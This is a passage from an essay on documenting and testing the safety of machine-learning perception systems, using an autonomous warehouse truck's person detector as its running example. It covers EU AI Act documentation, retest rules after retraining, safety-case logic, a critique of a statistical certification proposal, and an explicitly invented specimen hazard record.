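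Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the result. Suppose the truck fails to brake in 2 of 3,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then below about 6.3/3,000, or 1 in 476, with 95 percent confidence. A provider who had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 before testing would have to report a failure, while one who set the limit afterwards could choose 1 in 400 and report a pass.

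The Act still leaves the provider to choose the threshold, and the draft standard does not supply one. Two manufacturers of the same product could therefore both pass with very different failure rates.

### A trace from hazard to data and test

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires most of the documents that a reviewer would want. For the truck's trouble with crouching people, they might contain the following:

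| Part of Annex IV | Required content | Possible content for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Point 2(d) | Where training data came from; selection, labelling and cleaning | Number of images of crouching people, and who labelled them |
| Point 2(g) | Test data and metrics; test logs; signed and dated reports | Miss rate for crouching people |
| Point 3 | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Truck may hit a crouching person |
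| Point 5 | Description of the risk management system | Method, ratings and acceptance criteria |

The annex does not expressly require links between these parts, so a provider could complete all four and leave the reviewer to work out which images and which test belong to which hazard. The Act does require the information to be "clear and comprehensive", which gives a reviewer some grounds for demanding cross-references. The FDA's draft guidance also does not expressly require these links.

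The links should also run from data to hazard. If someone discovers that a contractor mislabelled 400 images, the record should show which hazards those images were meant to address, so the team knows which tests to repeat.

A complete trace still does not rule out a learned shortcut, such as recognising crouching workers by the open box that usually stands beside them. The National Academies recommend changing the background or other irrelevant details and checking whether the model's output changes. A record could list such a test next to the ordinary miss rate. Passing it would make one shortcut less likely, but testers can test only for shortcuts they suspect.

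### A rule for redoing the analysis after retraining

Annex IV of the AI Act requires a description of changes planned in advance and of relevant changes made during the product's life. The FDA accepts similar change plans. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of the product. These rules specify when a provider needs to involve an outsider, but not which old test results are still valid after a change.

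An average miss rate can hide the effect of retraining. Suppose versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the truck's detector each miss 30 people in the same 3,000 recorded encounters, a miss rate of 1 percent. If only 18 of the misses are the same, version 2.4 misses 12 people whom version 2.3 detected. Those 12 may have something in common, such as standing half hidden behind a pallet, that points to a new cause for the hazard log.

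A workable rule would have at least two parts. After any change to the model, the team repeats every test linked to a hazard and examines each new failure, even if the average result has improved. After any change to the system's surroundings or use, the team also searches for hazards again, because the existing tests cover only the hazards already listed. Manufacturers may object to the cost of repeating everything, but using recorded encounters reduces it. Developers who tune each version against the same recordings will gradually make the results look better than they are, so a separate test team should keep some recordings for its own use.

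### A format that another team could repeat

Current records are weakest on repeatability, judging by the NHS hazard logs and the radiotherapy scores. A published worksheet usually shows the final entries but omits those the team considered and rejected, so a second team cannot tell whether the first overlooked a hazard or dismissed it for a good reason.

To repeat an analysis, a second team needs the first team's system description, definition of a hazard, guide words or control diagram, and rating scales with examples. If a language model drafted any entries, the second team also needs the model's version and the prompts. Even then, the two teams' hazard lists will differ. To measure the difference, the first team can have outsiders redo a small part of the analysis, count the entries that match, and include the result in the record.

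Software can make some steps exactly repeatable. Christensen and colleagues designed their method for deriving an operational design domain so that the same data always produce the same domain, whatever order the data are in. The method also counts how often each condition occurred, which a reviewer can use to judge coverage. But two teams that record different flights will still get different domains, so the record has to explain how the team collected its data.

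### What a safety case can and cannot add

A hazard log records hazards one by one, while a safety case is an argument, based on the log's entries, that the whole system is safe enough. The National Academies place the safety case in the sixth of their eight assessment steps, verification and validation, so any gap in the hazard analysis, which is the first step, carries over into the safety case.

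Many safety cases argue in two steps. The developer has reduced the risk of every identified hazard to an acceptable level, so the system is acceptably safe. The conclusion follows only if the identified hazards account for nearly all of the risk:

total risk = risk from listed hazards + risk from missing hazards

Suppose a truck has four listed hazards, each leading to a serious injury once in a million hours, and one unlisted hazard that does so once in 10,000 hours. The listed hazards contribute 4 injuries per million hours and the unlisted one contributes 100. The total risk is therefore 26 times what the argument implies, even if every statement about the four listed hazards is true and well supported.

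A safety case can still help expose a gap. If the developer has to write "the hazard list is sufficiently complete" as a separate claim, a reviewer can ask for the evidence. Someone must then add any missing hazard to the log and analyse it before the argument can cover it.

### An official failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority, rather than the developer, set in advance an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, ε. The developer would then test the system and receive a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

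The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. It works as follows for a network that recognises pedestrians:

1. Take a sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly disturbed copies of each image, for example with added glare.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
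5. Average the results over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also used.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic emergency braking system. They borrow the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each has a weight ω for how often it occurs:

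Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept, but they name no network and report no measured failure rate. The method is also far from certifying such a system, because bringing the Hoeffding margin down to 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence would require ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, testing would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative but do not work out the sample size.

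The normal curve has a related problem, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of a thousand disturbed copies will rarely be more than four away. The tester can check the curve's shape where there are data, but the result depends on the part that is extrapolated. In an earlier comparison on small aircraft networks, RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact answer. If that means one percentage point, as it does in Levy and Perl's language-model comparison, an error of that size is ten million times the limit. The limit is also per hour, whereas the test gives a rate per disturbed image, and Levy and Perl do not convert one into the other.

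The most serious weakness is that the test starts with images the network already classifies correctly. A detector that misses everyone lying on the floor could pass, because the tester would leave out those images. The formula also adds up only the listed disturbances, and the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe was not a disturbance of the sensor. Levy and Perl accept that a badly chosen range could certify "compliance against a flawed metric" and that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs. They also let testers narrow the range if the scores do not follow a normal curve, provided the certificate marks the excluded part. The certificate could then cover only the conditions that suit the statistics.

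The division of labour is still a good idea. An official threshold would stop manufacturers from choosing their own, and outsiders could repeat the test without access to the model's internals. Levy and Perl require re-certification against the same two parameters after every "material" update. They do not define "material", but their requirement is still clearer than most current rules. For modest failure rates, an authority could keep this arrangement and replace the normal curve with a count of failures in realistic trials. It would still need a hazard analysis to decide which trials to run.

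### A specimen record

The following example record is entirely invented. It covers the warehouse truck's detector after retraining, with the lower scanner beam now fitted. The truck is limited to 1 metre per second, so its stopping distance is 1 metre on a dry floor and 1.5 metres on a wet one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Person detector, version 2.4, with its camera processing; file codes identify the exact model and training set |
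| Intended use | Indoor aisles, normal lighting, up to 1 m/s |
| Hazard | H-1: moving truck is closer to a person than its stopping distance |
| Detector's contribution | Reports a clear path when a person is ahead |
| Severity | Death or serious injury |
| Search | Team A used STPA and listed 36 causes; team B used HAZOP and listed 27, without seeing A's list; 18 causes match |
| Estimated gaps | 36 × 27 / 18 = 54 causes in total; 45 found, about 9 missing. In a trial with trained staff, 3 of 120 near misses were the only one of their kind, so about 2.5% of future ones may be new |
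| Acceptance criterion, set before testing | Truck fails to brake for no more than 1 person in 100,000, in each posture |
| Mix of encounters, from two weeks of site video | Standing or walking 94.9%; crouching 5%; lying 0.1% |
| Test result | Detector and scanner together: no failures in 3,000 standing or walking, 3,000 crouching and 600 lying encounters |
| Upper bounds | 1 in 733 for standing or walking and for crouching; 1 in 147 for lying; all three hold together with 95% confidence if the trials are independent |
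| Weaknesses of the test | Same 60 people and 50 places used repeatedly; dummies used for lying encounters |
| Trace | H-1 → cause 7, "person low in the image" → 14,000 training images, each labelled by two people → test T-12, from a different warehouse → signed report |
| Check for shortcuts | Boxes and pallets removed from 500 test images; 4 answers changed; under investigation |
| Change from version 2.3 | Detector alone newly misses 12 people, all half hidden; scanner stopped the truck each time; new cause added to the log |
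| Rule for changes | New model, camera or threshold: repeat all tests linked to H-1. New layout, clothing or type of near miss: repeat the search as well |
| Repeat by outsiders | Third team redid the analysis of one command, "stop braking", from the same documents; it found 9 of the 11 original causes and 1 new one |
| Files kept | System description, control diagram, guide words, both original lists, rejected entries with reasons |
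| Decision | Criterion not shown to be met. Trucks and people may use an aisle only at different times; opening the aisle gate cuts power to the truck |
| Status and owner | Open; site safety manager; review after six months or any change above |

The bounds come from the rule for tests without failures. For all three to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each has to hold with 98.3 percent confidence. For the larger groups, this gives a bound of ln(60)/3,000, or 1 in 733. The record keeps the postures separate because people lying down are so rare that if the truck missed every one of them, the overall failure rate would rise by only 1 in 1,000.

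The truck braked every time, but the tests fall short of the criterion by a factor of more than 100. The gate makes up the shortfall without relying on the detector. The manager therefore also has to assess the gate switch, a conventional part with a specification and known failure modes.
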